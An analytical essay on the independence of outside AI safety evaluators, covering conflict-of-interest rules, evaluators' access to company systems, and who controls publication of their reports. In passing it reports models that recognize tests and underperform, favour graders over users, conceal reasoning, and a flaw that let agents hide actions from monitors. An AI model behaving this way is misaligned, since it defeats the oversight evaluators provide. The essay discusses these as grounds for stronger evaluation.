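An evaluation meets Section 2.2 only if the "system provider", the company whose model is under evaluation, "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator".

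Section 2.4 of AEF-1 requires an evaluator to clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation. One item covers equity, including a stake that a competitor of the system provider holds in the evaluator. Another covers anyone working on the evaluation who also works for the system provider or a direct competitor. Because the section only requires disclosure, an evaluator could apparently disclose such an employee and still comply. AEF-1 therefore stops an evaluator from claiming independence if the company controls it, but leaves readers to decide how much a conflicted employee matters.

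METR has its own policy of mitigating conflicts of interest where it can and disclosing the rest in its reports. It asks whether a reasonable outsider would lose trust, the same test Bak-Coleman applied to the evaluators' funding. As part of the test, staff write down how the conflicted person contributed to the assessment. The test can catch ties that nobody thought to put on a checklist, but METR's staff have to imagine the outsider, and people who know and respect a colleague are likely to imagine a fairly trusting one.

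Apollo's rules leave less to judgment. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from working on its evaluation. Apollo also refuses unrelated grants or investments from organizations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. But it generally asks those organizations to pay a fair market rate for the work, a payment METR would not accept.

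### How auditors and nuclear inspectors handle the same ties

Accountants and nuclear inspectors have had decades to work out rules for these situations. The US rules for auditors of listed companies come mainly from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the accounting profession's own code. Resident inspectors at nuclear plants work for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, so they fall under federal ethics law and the agency's policies.

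| Tie | Financial auditors | Resident nuclear inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in the company | Audit team members, their spouses and their dependents may not directly own any | Inspectors, their spouses and their minor children may not own shares in the nuclear companies on the agency's list |
| Former job there | May not audit any period in which they worked there | Normally stay off matters involving the former employer for one year |
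| Talks about a future job | Must report the talks and leave the audit until they end | Must stay off matters that affect the company; taking part can be a crime |
| Moving to the company | One-year wait before taking a top executive or finance post | May never represent the company before the government on specific matters they handled |
| Time with one company | Five years for the lead partner, then five years away | Seven years at one plant, under the agency's long-standing limit |
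| Other business | No bookkeeping, valuation, internal audit, management or certain other services for the client | The government pays their salary |

Most of these rules apply whether or not a particular person could stay impartial. An auditor would hardly falsify a client's accounts to raise the value of ten shares, but the SEC still bans owning them because a fixed rule is easy to check and leaves no room for dispute. The federal rule on former employers is more flexible. It depends on whether a reasonable person who knew the facts would question the inspector's impartiality, which is close to METR's test. Unlike METR's test, though, the federal rule lets an agency official, rather than the inspector's own team, decide whether the inspector may take part anyway.

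### Former employees and consultants

Bak-Coleman's simplest complaint is that AEF-1's employment question covers only jobs held at the same time as the evaluation. Someone who left OpenAI on Friday could start evaluating it on Monday and truthfully answer "no". He contrasts this with the scientific journal PNAS, which counts competing interests from the 48 months before submission. He says every conflict-of-interest policy he has read includes a period like this.

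He is clearly right about the wording. Section 2.4 could be read to require evaluators to disclose any relevant conflict, even if no question asks about it, but his examples suggest that evaluators don't always read it so broadly. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI, joined METR and was credited for work on METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, which evaluated OpenAI among others. The report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention his earlier job. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and is listed as a contributor on the system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) for its GPT-4o model. He later coauthored a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o's behavior on mental health.

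The older rules would treat these cases differently. The page that Bak-Coleman cites for Cunningham's move dates from September 2025, about eight months before METR's report, so a one-year rule would probably have kept him off the OpenAI part. An auditor's rule would have stopped him only if the report covered his time at the company. Hewitt's consulting was about persuasion and the later report was about mental health, so he wasn't exactly checking his own work, but readers would still want to know about the consulting.

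Neither example shows that anyone softened a finding. Former employees can also be unusually harsh, and some of OpenAI's best-known critics used to work there. Readers can't tell in advance which way a past job might bias an evaluator, which is a reason to disclose past jobs rather than treat them all as disqualifying.

Any such rule also needs a limit on how far back it reaches. In his first essay, Bak-Coleman gives the example of Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, an AI standards organization. Hedley was once OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser, and has since worked at a university research center and a philanthropic fund and helped found a forecasting institute. If a job that many moves ago disqualifies someone, very few people who understand AI companies will be eligible. Requiring disclosure for four years and banning evaluators from assessing a former employer for one year seems roughly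 right to me, though nobody has tested any particular number in this field.

### Job talks during an evaluation

AEF-1's employment question also doesn't cover job offers, and Bak-Coleman cites a recent example. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The checklist answer for simultaneous employment was still "No", which was correct as the question was worded.

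METR does not seem to have hidden the job talks. Bak-Coleman's link for them leads to disclosures in METR's own report, which apparently go beyond what the checklist required. But disclosure may not have been enough. An auditor in the same position would have had to leave the audit until the talks ended, and a federal inspector who carried on could have committed a crime.

Readers had to take an unusual amount of this assessment on trust. METR spent 11 weeks on it with internal data and staff interviews, and Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR found most convincing. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR admitted the public has to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.) Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had "complete independence"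 to form its conclusions, and also that "we redacted a lot", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Outsiders who can't check the evidence have more reason to care about who interpreted it.

The finding doesn't show whether the job talks mattered. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic had said in August that it didn't believe its models had reached the point of making two years of progress in one. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a comment by Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the new report as showing that the company had probably reached that point. This result was awkward for Anthropic's safety team, but the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome the news that its research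 had doubled in speed. An evaluator who wanted to please Anthropic could therefore have had trouble deciding which answer to give.

In May, a review by METR (2026) found that a section of Anthropic's risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. This suggests that METR as an organization is willing to criticize Anthropic, but it is little evidence that an individual employee who might take a job there would be.

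Under METR's test, a reasonable outsider would probably trust the November assessment somewhat less after learning of the talks. How much less should depend on when the talks began and which parts the person worked on. The auditors' rule seems better than disclosure here, because stepping aside for a few weeks is a small burden compared with the doubt it removes. Embedding will also make these situations more common, because a company that works beside a talented evaluator for months will naturally think of hiring that person, even if it has no wish to influence the report.

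### Investments by a competitor

Section 2.2 of AEF-1 bars the company under evaluation from controlling its evaluator, but doesn't bar the company's rivals from doing so. Bak-Coleman points out that OpenAI could control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic, and Anthropic could control one that assesses OpenAI, without breaching that section. An evaluator would still have to disclose a rival's equity stake in it.

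Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which OpenAI announced as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire's $50 million funding round in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't bar the work. He adds that it isn't clear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

The letter is stricter than AEF-1 on this point. It rules out ownership or governance by "frontier AI companies" in general, so an evaluator that Anthropic controlled would fail even when it evaluated OpenAI. Whether Goodfire fails depends on what "owned" means. A minority investor in a funding round does own part of the company, but the signatories more likely meant a controlling owner. They could clarify this by stating an ownership percentage.

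A stake held by a rival creates different problems from a stake held by the company under evaluation. Anthropic's investment in Goodfire gives Goodfire no obvious reason to go easy on OpenAI. It might give Goodfire a slight reason to be harsh, and OpenAI could use it to dismiss a critical report. Goodfire will also see confidential OpenAI material that Anthropic would want. OpenAI chose Goodfire anyway, and it is well placed to protect its secrets by contract. The investment would be a much more serious problem if Goodfire evaluated Anthropic, and Apollo's rules would forbid Apollo from taking such an investment at all.

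The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology let panelists with a relevant tie join a discussion but not vote on the recommendations the tie affects. They treat a tie to a company as relevant if the company makes a product that competes with one under discussion. In an AI evaluation, someone with a stake in a rival could similarly help design and run the tests while other people wrote the conclusions. This compromise works for individuals but not for Goodfire, where the whole organization has the tie.

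Strict rules about ties to competitors would also cover more evaluators than they appear to. Google owns part of Anthropic and Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, so an evaluator with Google as an investor has some connection to two frontier AI companies, Google and Anthropic. A rule that bars evaluators controlled by any of these companies, and requires disclosure of smaller stakes, would deal with the worst cases without excluding every evaluator that has raised money in the industry.

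### Family, friends, donors and future invitations

Bak-Coleman invents a story to show how much AEF-1's checklist could miss. Two siblings, Raggedy Ann and Raggedy Andy, start an AI company with their father's money. Andy gives his shares to Ann, leaves, and founds an evaluation organization that their father's charity funds. While he is evaluating the company, Ann offers him a job at four times his salary, with equity to replace what he gave up. Andy writes a favorable report and takes the job. Bak-Coleman claims that no specific question on the checklist would catch any of this.

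The general duty in Section 2.4 would surely cover Andy's situation, because only a foolish or dishonest evaluator would call these ties irrelevant. But a checklist is partly meant for such evaluators, and specific questions are harder to evade.

AEF-1 does address shares held directly by a spouse, an equivalent partner or a dependent. The SEC's rules count the same relatives' shares as an auditor's own. The SEC also disqualifies an auditor whose sister owns more than 5% of the client or controls it, but generally not one whose sister owns only a few shares. It also disqualifies an auditor whose parent, sibling or adult child runs the client or has an important role in its accounts. Ann would fail both tests. AEF-1 could adopt these rules almost unchanged, replacing the accounting roles with "responsible for the models or safety practices under evaluation".

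Friendships are harder to judge, because AI safety is a small field in which many people have worked together or have friends at the companies, and no profession has a good fixed rule for friendship. METR's reasonable-person test is probably the best available tool, preferably applied by someone outside the evaluation team. Ties between evaluators also matter when one checks another's work. Bak-Coleman notes that Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was previously a founding adviser at Transluce. That tie would be relevant if Transluce reviewed a METR report.

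Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 lets donors keep their stakes in AI companies undisclosed. This gap would be easy to narrow. Evaluators could name any donor who provides more than, say, 5% of their income and ask that donor about AI holdings. A pooled fund might not be able to answer, and readers could take that into account.

His remaining objection is that AEF-1 can't deal with a company's power over future access. Andy worries that the company won't invite him back if his evaluation isn't glowing. Nearly every evaluator that needs a company's permission has the same worry, so disclosing it would tell readers almost nothing, and recusal wouldn't remove an evaluator's wish to return.

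Bak-Coleman blames many of AEF-1's gaps on how it was drafted. He counts 39 references, nearly all specific to AI and about a third self-citations, and finds that it doesn't engage with the large literature on conflicts of interest. The medical journal editors' policy, by contrast, takes about a page. He has a point, since most of the missing questions are standard in other fields and would be easy to add.

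### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

Faculty, the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic chose, is a harder case than Goodfire. Its parent company, Accenture, is a consulting firm rather than a frontier AI company, but it makes money from Anthropic's technology. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a multi-year partnership to bring Claude to large businesses. As part of it, Accenture planned to train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude.

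AEF-1's prohibition probably doesn't disqualify Faculty. Anthropic funds the evaluation work directly, but funding one project doesn't give it financial control over Accenture, which has annual revenue of about $70 billion. Even if Anthropic's whole billion-dollar commitment went to Accenture over five years, it would be about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue over that period.

The letter's ban on other significant business is more of a problem for this arrangement. A partnership that involves training 30,000 people is significant commercial business on any ordinary reading, so it is not very convincing to argue that Accenture is too large for its business with Anthropic to be significant. Looking only at Faculty is not a very convincing defense either, because Faculty's managers answer to Accenture, and Accenture has told its clients and staff that Claude is an important part of its future. A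 report that found serious safety problems at Anthropic could make Claude harder for Accenture to sell.

An accounting firm would not be allowed to audit a client if they had this kind of partnership. The SEC generally bars auditors from having direct business relationships with their audit clients, except for buying the client's products as an ordinary customer. The rule covers the whole firm, so moving the auditors into a separate subsidiary would not help. Accenture could still reduce the conflict, but not end it, by giving Faculty a separate board, keeping its staff's bonuses independent of sales of Claude, and publishing how much Accenture earns from Anthropic-related work.

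Disqualifying every firm that sells AI services would, however, exclude most of the large consulting firms, which have people, secure facilities and experience with complicated organizations. METR is tiny by comparison, so evaluation might stay small for years. A narrower restriction could follow the accounting rules, which make a firm choose between auditing a client and selling it other services. Accenture could then evaluate only companies whose models it doesn't help to sell, though it might have trouble finding one.

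### How long an evaluator should stay

An evaluator can also become too close to a company by working there for a long time. Rotation limits exist for this reason and apply even to people with no shares, relatives or job offers at the company. The letter contains no such limit, although embedded evaluators share offices with the people they assess.

METR often works with Anthropic. METR's *Updates* list six pieces of work on Anthropic's models or safety practices between March and November 2026, including reviews of risk reports and an attack on Anthropic's internal monitoring. This experience is valuable because someone who has read the last three risk reports is more likely to notice what is missing from the fourth. It also means METR's staff will have spent a lot of time with the same few people at Anthropic.

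A five-year or seven-year limit wouldn't affect anyone yet, because the embedded arrangements began only this autumn. AI companies change much faster than power plants or listed manufacturers, so there is a case for a shorter limit, perhaps two or three years for the person who leads an embedded team. Rotating individuals would be better than rotating whole organizations, at least while there are so few evaluators. The new leader could still learn from colleagues who know the company's systems.

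### What strict rules would cost

Auditors usually train at accounting firms and move to their clients later, so the profession has a large supply of people who have never worked for the companies they audit. AI evaluation lacks a similar supply because many of the people who best understand how companies train and monitor frontier models learned it inside those companies.

Safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how a company trained a model, so METR recruits from the same pool of people as AI companies. Beth Barnes of METR (posting as elizabethbarnes) says the main constraint on its work is a shortage of excellent researchers and engineers. Koivula and Tlaie acknowledge that this creates a conflict of interest, because assessors who come from AI companies may still hold shares in them or may later go back to work there.

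But most of Bak-Coleman's fixes would not shrink this pool. PNAS's 48-month rule requires only disclosure, and an evaluator can list a former employer without losing anyone. An employee who leaves an evaluation during job talks misses one project for a short time. A rule against holding shares in the company under evaluation costs an employee money, perhaps a great deal, but the evaluator keeps the employee's expertise. Shares in a private company can be hard to sell, so the employee could work on evaluations of other companies until the shares can be sold.

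Bans on evaluating a former employer sacrifice more expertise, and the loss grows quickly with the length of the ban. A researcher who leaves OpenAI still knows a lot about how it works a year later. After four years, most of that knowledge will be out of date, so a four-year ban would waste much of what made the person worth hiring. The researcher could evaluate Anthropic in the meantime, but anyone who still held OpenAI shares would then have a stake in one of Anthropic's competitors.

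A ban on joining an AI company after evaluating it is the rule most likely to drive people away from evaluation work. A young researcher might spend two years at METR but hesitate if this closed off some of the best-paid jobs in the field. The Sarbanes-Oxley rule is much narrower, since it lasts one year and covers only a few senior posts. An AI version could bar people who led an evaluation from running the teams they had assessed. A junior evaluator could still take an ordinary engineering job at the company, as long as the job talks began after the evaluation ended.

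## How much must an evaluator be allowed to see?

An evaluator with no ties to a company can still reach the wrong conclusion if the company chooses the evidence. Suppose a company runs ten internal tests of a model, two give worrying results, and it shows an outside evaluator only the other eight. The evaluator honestly reports that the model looks fine, without the company editing the report. Access to evidence is therefore part of independence, as are funding and staffing.

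In Gujarat, a second team could turn up at a plant unannounced and take its own reading from the boiler stack. An AI evaluator, by contrast, usually has to ask the company to open an account, share a file or introduce an employee, and each request gives the company a chance to refuse.

### What each level of access can show

Most outside evaluators have black-box access, which means they send a model questions, usually through an API (the connection that software developers use), and read the answers. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, noted in April that these evaluators typically can't examine a model's weights, activations or gradients. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, activations are the values it computes while answering, and gradients show how small changes to the weights would change the answer.

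Black-box testing is good at proving that a model can do something dangerous, because one clear success is enough, but much worse at proving that it can't. A model may fail because it lacks the skill, because its safeguards stopped it, because the testers prompted it poorly, or because it detected the test and underperformed. Testers can tell some of these explanations apart if the company also gives them a version without safeguards and the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. With the weights, they can also retrain the model to see whether a hidden skill appears.

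An evaluator can't learn everything from a model's weights. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's past assessments of DeepSeek and Qwen models as having no company involvement. The models' Chinese developers publish the weights, so METR didn't need permission to examine them. But METR couldn't learn from the weights whether anyone at DeepSeek had ignored a warning, or what the model did when the company's own staff used it. To find out, an evaluator needs internal records and people to interview.

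The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) tried to fill this gap with a taxonomy for tests of dangerous capabilities. They look separately at what evaluators can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how much time they get. They then describe three levels of access:

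- **AL1** is black-box access with minimal information. It can support the claim that a model has a dangerous ability, if the evaluators find one.
- **AL2** is partial ("grey-box") access with substantial information. Evaluators at this level have a better chance of explaining why a model failed a task.
- **AL3** is full ("white-box") access with comprehensive information. It gives the best support for the claim that a model lacks an ability, because the evaluators can try much harder to bring the ability out.

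These levels are about what a model can do, so they don't directly cover whether a company keeps its safety promises. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, also covers the company's practices. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels, from time-limited audits of particular systems (AAL-1) to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor (AAL-4). At the lowest level, an auditor can report what it found, but readers have to trust that the company supplied honest information. At higher levels, the auditor checks more of this for itself. Only near the top could an auditor credibly claim that the company wasn't hiding a serious problem.

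METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was based on an intermediate level of access. The participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR could test the models itself, but for much of the rest it relied on what the companies told it.

A short deadline can also make good access much less useful. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent only six days at OpenAI over three visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had significantly worse judgment than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the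 agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

### Models that recognize tests

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) links to an Apollo essay arguing that meaningful external testing requires embedded evaluators. A large part of the problem is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, which Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI found affects how models behave. That work also found that as reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues, models can increasingly favor satisfying a grader over doing what the user asked.

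The evaluator needs evidence from situations that nobody designed as a test, because more tests of the same kind won't solve this. Very little of that evidence is available through an API. Training records can show whether the company accidentally rewarded deception. Logs can show what the model did when employees gave it ordinary work, and comparing checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different points in training) can show when its behavior changed.

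Apollo would get more work if companies accepted this argument, but the argument still seems right for questions about how a model behaves when it thinks nobody is watching. It is somewhat weaker for questions about skill, because a specialist can learn a lot about a model's knowledge of dangerous viruses by asking it, although its answers could understate that knowledge.

Deeper access may not be enough either. A model that conceals its reasoning in a test might also conceal it in ordinary work, leaving no sign of it in the logs. As part of its current project at OpenAI, Apollo is therefore examining whether anyone could detect the relevant reasoning. Apollo also tests for evaluation awareness, and did so for Meta's Muse Spark in May, according to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*.

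### The letter's fifth condition

The fifth condition in the Minimum Conditions letter measures evaluators' access against that of senior employees who do comparable work. The letter doesn't list the files evaluators should see. METR similarly wrote in October that people running outside experiments on unreleased models would ideally have the same code and infrastructure access as an employee who studies similar questions.

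Using an employee's access as the standard is a clever way to write the rule. A list of required access would go out of date as training methods changed, and companies could argue about every item on it. A company can't easily claim that some kind of access is technically impossible when its own staff have it every day. Specifying a senior employee also helps, since a junior one may see only one project.

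The letter also sets a demanding standard for access. Its exceptions cover the data of customers and other third parties but not the company's own trade secrets. Evaluators would therefore see those secrets, and the company would have to protect them through confidentiality rules and redactions.

But this standard depends on how much access the company gives its own employees. A company that keeps its risk team out of important systems could keep evaluators out too and still comply. If the company has no risk team, there is nothing to compare with. Some questions also require more access than employees have. For example, a risk researcher may never see the messages in which executives decided to ignore the risk team and launch.

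Employees also learn a lot that no access list includes, because they hear colleagues complain and know whom to ask. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said interviews with employees "help you find your blind spots", according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report.

The companies tend to favor tailoring access to the question instead. The Frontier Model Forum talks of "fit-for-purpose" assessments, and OpenAI says its assessors get access "based on what each evaluation needs". This works well enough for a narrow question, such as whether a safeguard blocks requests for help with a weapon, but badly when evaluators are looking for problems nobody has noticed, because they can't say in advance which files they will need. OpenAI itself wants its assessors to "uncover failures we may not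 have anticipated", as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes it.

### What OpenAI agreed to in November

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations on November 16. Their terms differ a lot.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it can see | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo (six people for four months) | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect this | Selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and records of flagged behavior | OpenAI approves which employees it may speak to and can withhold material |
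| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, records of what the model did in training and tests, and monitoring records | Covers a single training run |
| Transluce (six weeks from early December) | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents | OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on requests for more access |
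| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

This is considerably more than black-box access. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said that the assessors were getting "some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". OpenAI notes in its account of external testing that it has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4. But with training data and monitoring records, an evaluator can ask different questions.

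OpenAI says the assessments will complement its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. It also says that public reports from outsiders can give people a clearer view of how AI companies manage risk, and that the program supports its commitments under the White House accord. But thezvi points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Checking this was the first job Amodei had in mind for embedded evaluators, and it is the job for which they most need to see the company as an employee does.

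METR's project shows why it matters who sets the scope. OpenAI chose its largest run, which is not an easy case, and METR can set its own priorities within it. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was narrower than METR's proposal, which envisioned a broad survey of misalignment. According to thezvi, METR had also asked to analyze internal incidents like the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI and METR have preliminarily agreed on a second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but haven't yet agreed on its scope.

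Apollo's main difficulty is likely to be getting access to employees. OpenAI selects which employees Apollo may speak to, and if anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. That would discourage most employees who had something awkward to report. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees. According to Von Arx, only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees at all, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages.

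Goodfire's role looks different from those of the other three. It specializes in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and will help OpenAI debug its training and improve alignment. It also plans to publish what it learns. This could be very useful, but thezvi thinks it looks like contract work, which seems fair. A company that hires specialists to improve its product hasn't submitted to an outside check, even if they work in the same building as the evaluators.

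### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired say it did not. All three had been closely involved with the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and they argue that the new structure makes it easy for OpenAI to keep things hidden. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the investigators, called Altman's September statement about employee-like access "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mikita Balesni wrote that in his last week at OpenAI he saw outside evaluators negotiating over small improvements in access. He asked his colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?", since Altman had already promised employee-like access, and he says nobody had a good answer.

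The three may well be angry with OpenAI, and the parent organization of Mother Jones, which is similarly critical, is suing the company. But their basic point doesn't depend on their impartiality, because one of the assessors agrees with it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Unlike ordinary employees, its assessors worked for only six weeks, did not use Slack and needed permission to talk to most staff.

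OpenAI told NPR that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. The first claim is only partly true, because although no standard binds OpenAI, the Minimum Conditions letter had been public for two months. OpenAI had also published its own principles in September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

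The agreements are easier to defend as a first step. OpenAI had no legal duty to sign them, and it picked credible organizations. Neither side has much experience with outsiders examining unreleased models and training records for months, so a trial period makes sense. Nathan Calvin of the AI policy group Encode, who called METR's project extremely narrow, still considers the collaborations reasonable if they lead to better ones. Transluce and OpenAI plan a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models and to information about how test results affect release decisions, but they haven't finalized the details.

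Outsiders will be able to check some of this, because Transluce plans to publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how that affected its conclusions. If OpenAI grants most of the requests and the 2027 agreement is clearly broader, the view that this was a first step will look right, but if the next round is another four narrow projects, Korbak will have a good argument that narrow projects were the plan.

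Two months after the letter came out, Transluce, which founded the Forum behind it, agreed to much less access than the fifth condition requires. Transluce was open about this and may have been right to accept, since it would probably have learned nothing by refusing. But a minimum does little to strengthen evaluators' bargaining position if its main sponsor accepts less access than it requires.

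### What Anthropic allows

Anthropic's arrangement with METR looks closer to the letter's standard. It calls for access roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, which is almost the measure the letter uses. Amodei also promised that the access would be ongoing, whereas Apollo's and Transluce's projects at OpenAI have end dates.

METR has also been able to study Anthropic itself as a company. In its November assessment, METR estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which nobody could do by testing a finished model. None of OpenAI's November agreements covers a comparable question.

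"Roughly equivalent" still leaves Anthropic some discretion, however, and the requests it refuses will show most clearly how it uses that discretion. It is less clear what Faculty, Anthropic's other embedded evaluator, will be able to see. Because Faculty's parent company sells services built on Claude, readers have more reason to ask whether Anthropic selected the evidence.

### Trade secrets and security

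AI companies worry that an evaluator's staff could take proprietary information to rivals, according to *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The worry is reasonable, because METR has people inside Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI, and people move between evaluators and AI companies. Information can leak without anyone copying a file. An evaluator who knows that one company wasted six months on a training method could save a rival six months by seeming unenthusiastic when the rival mentions it. Theft of a model's weights would be far worse, because the thief would have the model itself.

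An evaluation can be useful even under tight physical security. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring AI agents. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, but OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and they worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building. They still found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors.

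A company employee who sits beside the evaluators learns what they suspect, and the people the evaluators interview will be more careful about what they say. An observer makes sense in a room where someone could copy the model's weights. But in an interview about whether managers ignored a warning, the observer should at least not report to those managers.

Another option is to ban evaluators from working at two AI companies at once, perhaps with a waiting period between them. OpenAI's protocols already include a section on conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. Such a rule would do little harm if it applied to individuals, because METR could send different people to Anthropic and OpenAI, as large accounting firms use separate teams for competing clients. A ban on whole organizations would be much more damaging, since METR would have to choose one company and the other would lose METR's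 experience. Even the ban on individuals has a drawback, because someone who has worked inside two companies is well placed to notice that one of them skips a check the other considers essential.

Charnock and colleagues think that technical measures and safeguards from other industries can probably deal with most of the security problems. Some of OpenAI's restrictions are hard to explain by security. Apollo's team can already see training data and unreleased models, so talking to one more employee would add little to the risk of a leak. Slack is harder because it probably contains legal advice, personnel matters and customers' information, but OpenAI could open only the channels about training, safety and incidents.

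OpenAI can also withhold material from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible or poses security risks, or to protect intellectual property. The intellectual property exception could cover almost anything, since nearly every detail of how OpenAI trains a model is valuable to its competitors. A narrower rule would let evaluators read such material on site without taking copies, and have someone other than the responsible manager decide on exceptions. Transluce's agreement goes some way toward this. If Transluce and its contact at OpenAI disagree about access, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce describes that committee as independent, but it is part of OpenAI's foundation, so no one outside OpenAI can order the company to grant access.

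## Who decides what an evaluator may publish?

An evaluator with deep access to a company's systems also learns the company's secrets. AI companies therefore have evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements first, and these usually give the company some say over what the evaluator publishes. A contract can give the company four different powers:

- With a right to comment, the company reads a draft and objects to errors or wording, but the evaluator decides what to change.
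- With a right to redact, it removes confidential material and the evaluator publishes the rest.
- With a right to approve, it has to agree to the text before the evaluator can publish.
- With a veto, it can stop publication altogether.

In practice these powers overlap. If a report needs the company's approval and there is no deadline, the company can veto it by never answering. A right to redact can be almost as strong as a veto if the contract defines "confidential" broadly enough to cover the main finding. Even a company that can only comment has some influence over an evaluator who hopes to be invited back.

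Evaluators have good reasons of their own to withhold some information. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), the Canadian AI Safety Institute recommends transparency by default. It would withhold dangerous test material, techniques for breaking a model's safeguards, and some test questions, which developers could otherwise use to train later models. It also suggests giving the public enough detail to understand the result, letting governments and other trusted bodies see more sensitive information, and giving the developer the details it needs to fix the problem. The institute doesn't include trade secrets among its reasons for withholding information, but they are the AI companies' main concern.

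### What the Minimum Conditions letter would allow

The AI Evaluator Forum letter requires "full editorial control" in its first condition, on independence, and sets out the practical terms in its third. It calls on companies to limit the scope of non-disclosure agreements, to let evaluators communicate with the board promptly and without filtering, and to let them publish their findings and evidence. A company could redact material only through a time-limited process and only to protect "critical interests" in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety. It would have no right to approve or veto a report.

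The list includes intellectual property, but not embarrassment or the share price. Intellectual property will probably cause the most arguments. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that what the companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with information relevant to judging a model's risk. For example, the way a company rewarded a model in training may explain why the model lies, but the company may also regard that method as a valuable secret. The word "critical" should exclude trivial secrets, but the letter doesn't provide for a neutral party to decide which secrets are critical.

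"Time-limited" more naturally means that the company has a fixed number of days to request redactions, after which the evaluator may publish. This would stop a company from delaying a report until it had replaced the model. The term could also mean that the redactions expire, so that the public eventually sees the missing evidence. Both rules would be useful, and the signatories could easily ask for them.

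Contact with the board matters most when the company has redacted a lot. The evaluator can show directors evidence that the public can't see, and directors can overrule or replace the chief executive. The contact has to be unfiltered, or the managers whose work the evaluator criticized may summarize the criticism. Directors might still prefer to keep a problem quiet, but they would find it harder to claim later that nobody had told them.

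### What OpenAI's earlier contracts said

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. One agreement allowed a tester to use its work in research publications only after submitting them to OpenAI for "review and approval in writing". OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy. A right to redact is enough to protect confidentiality, but approval over factual accuracy gives a company much more control over what is published, because the company and its evaluator may disagree about the facts.

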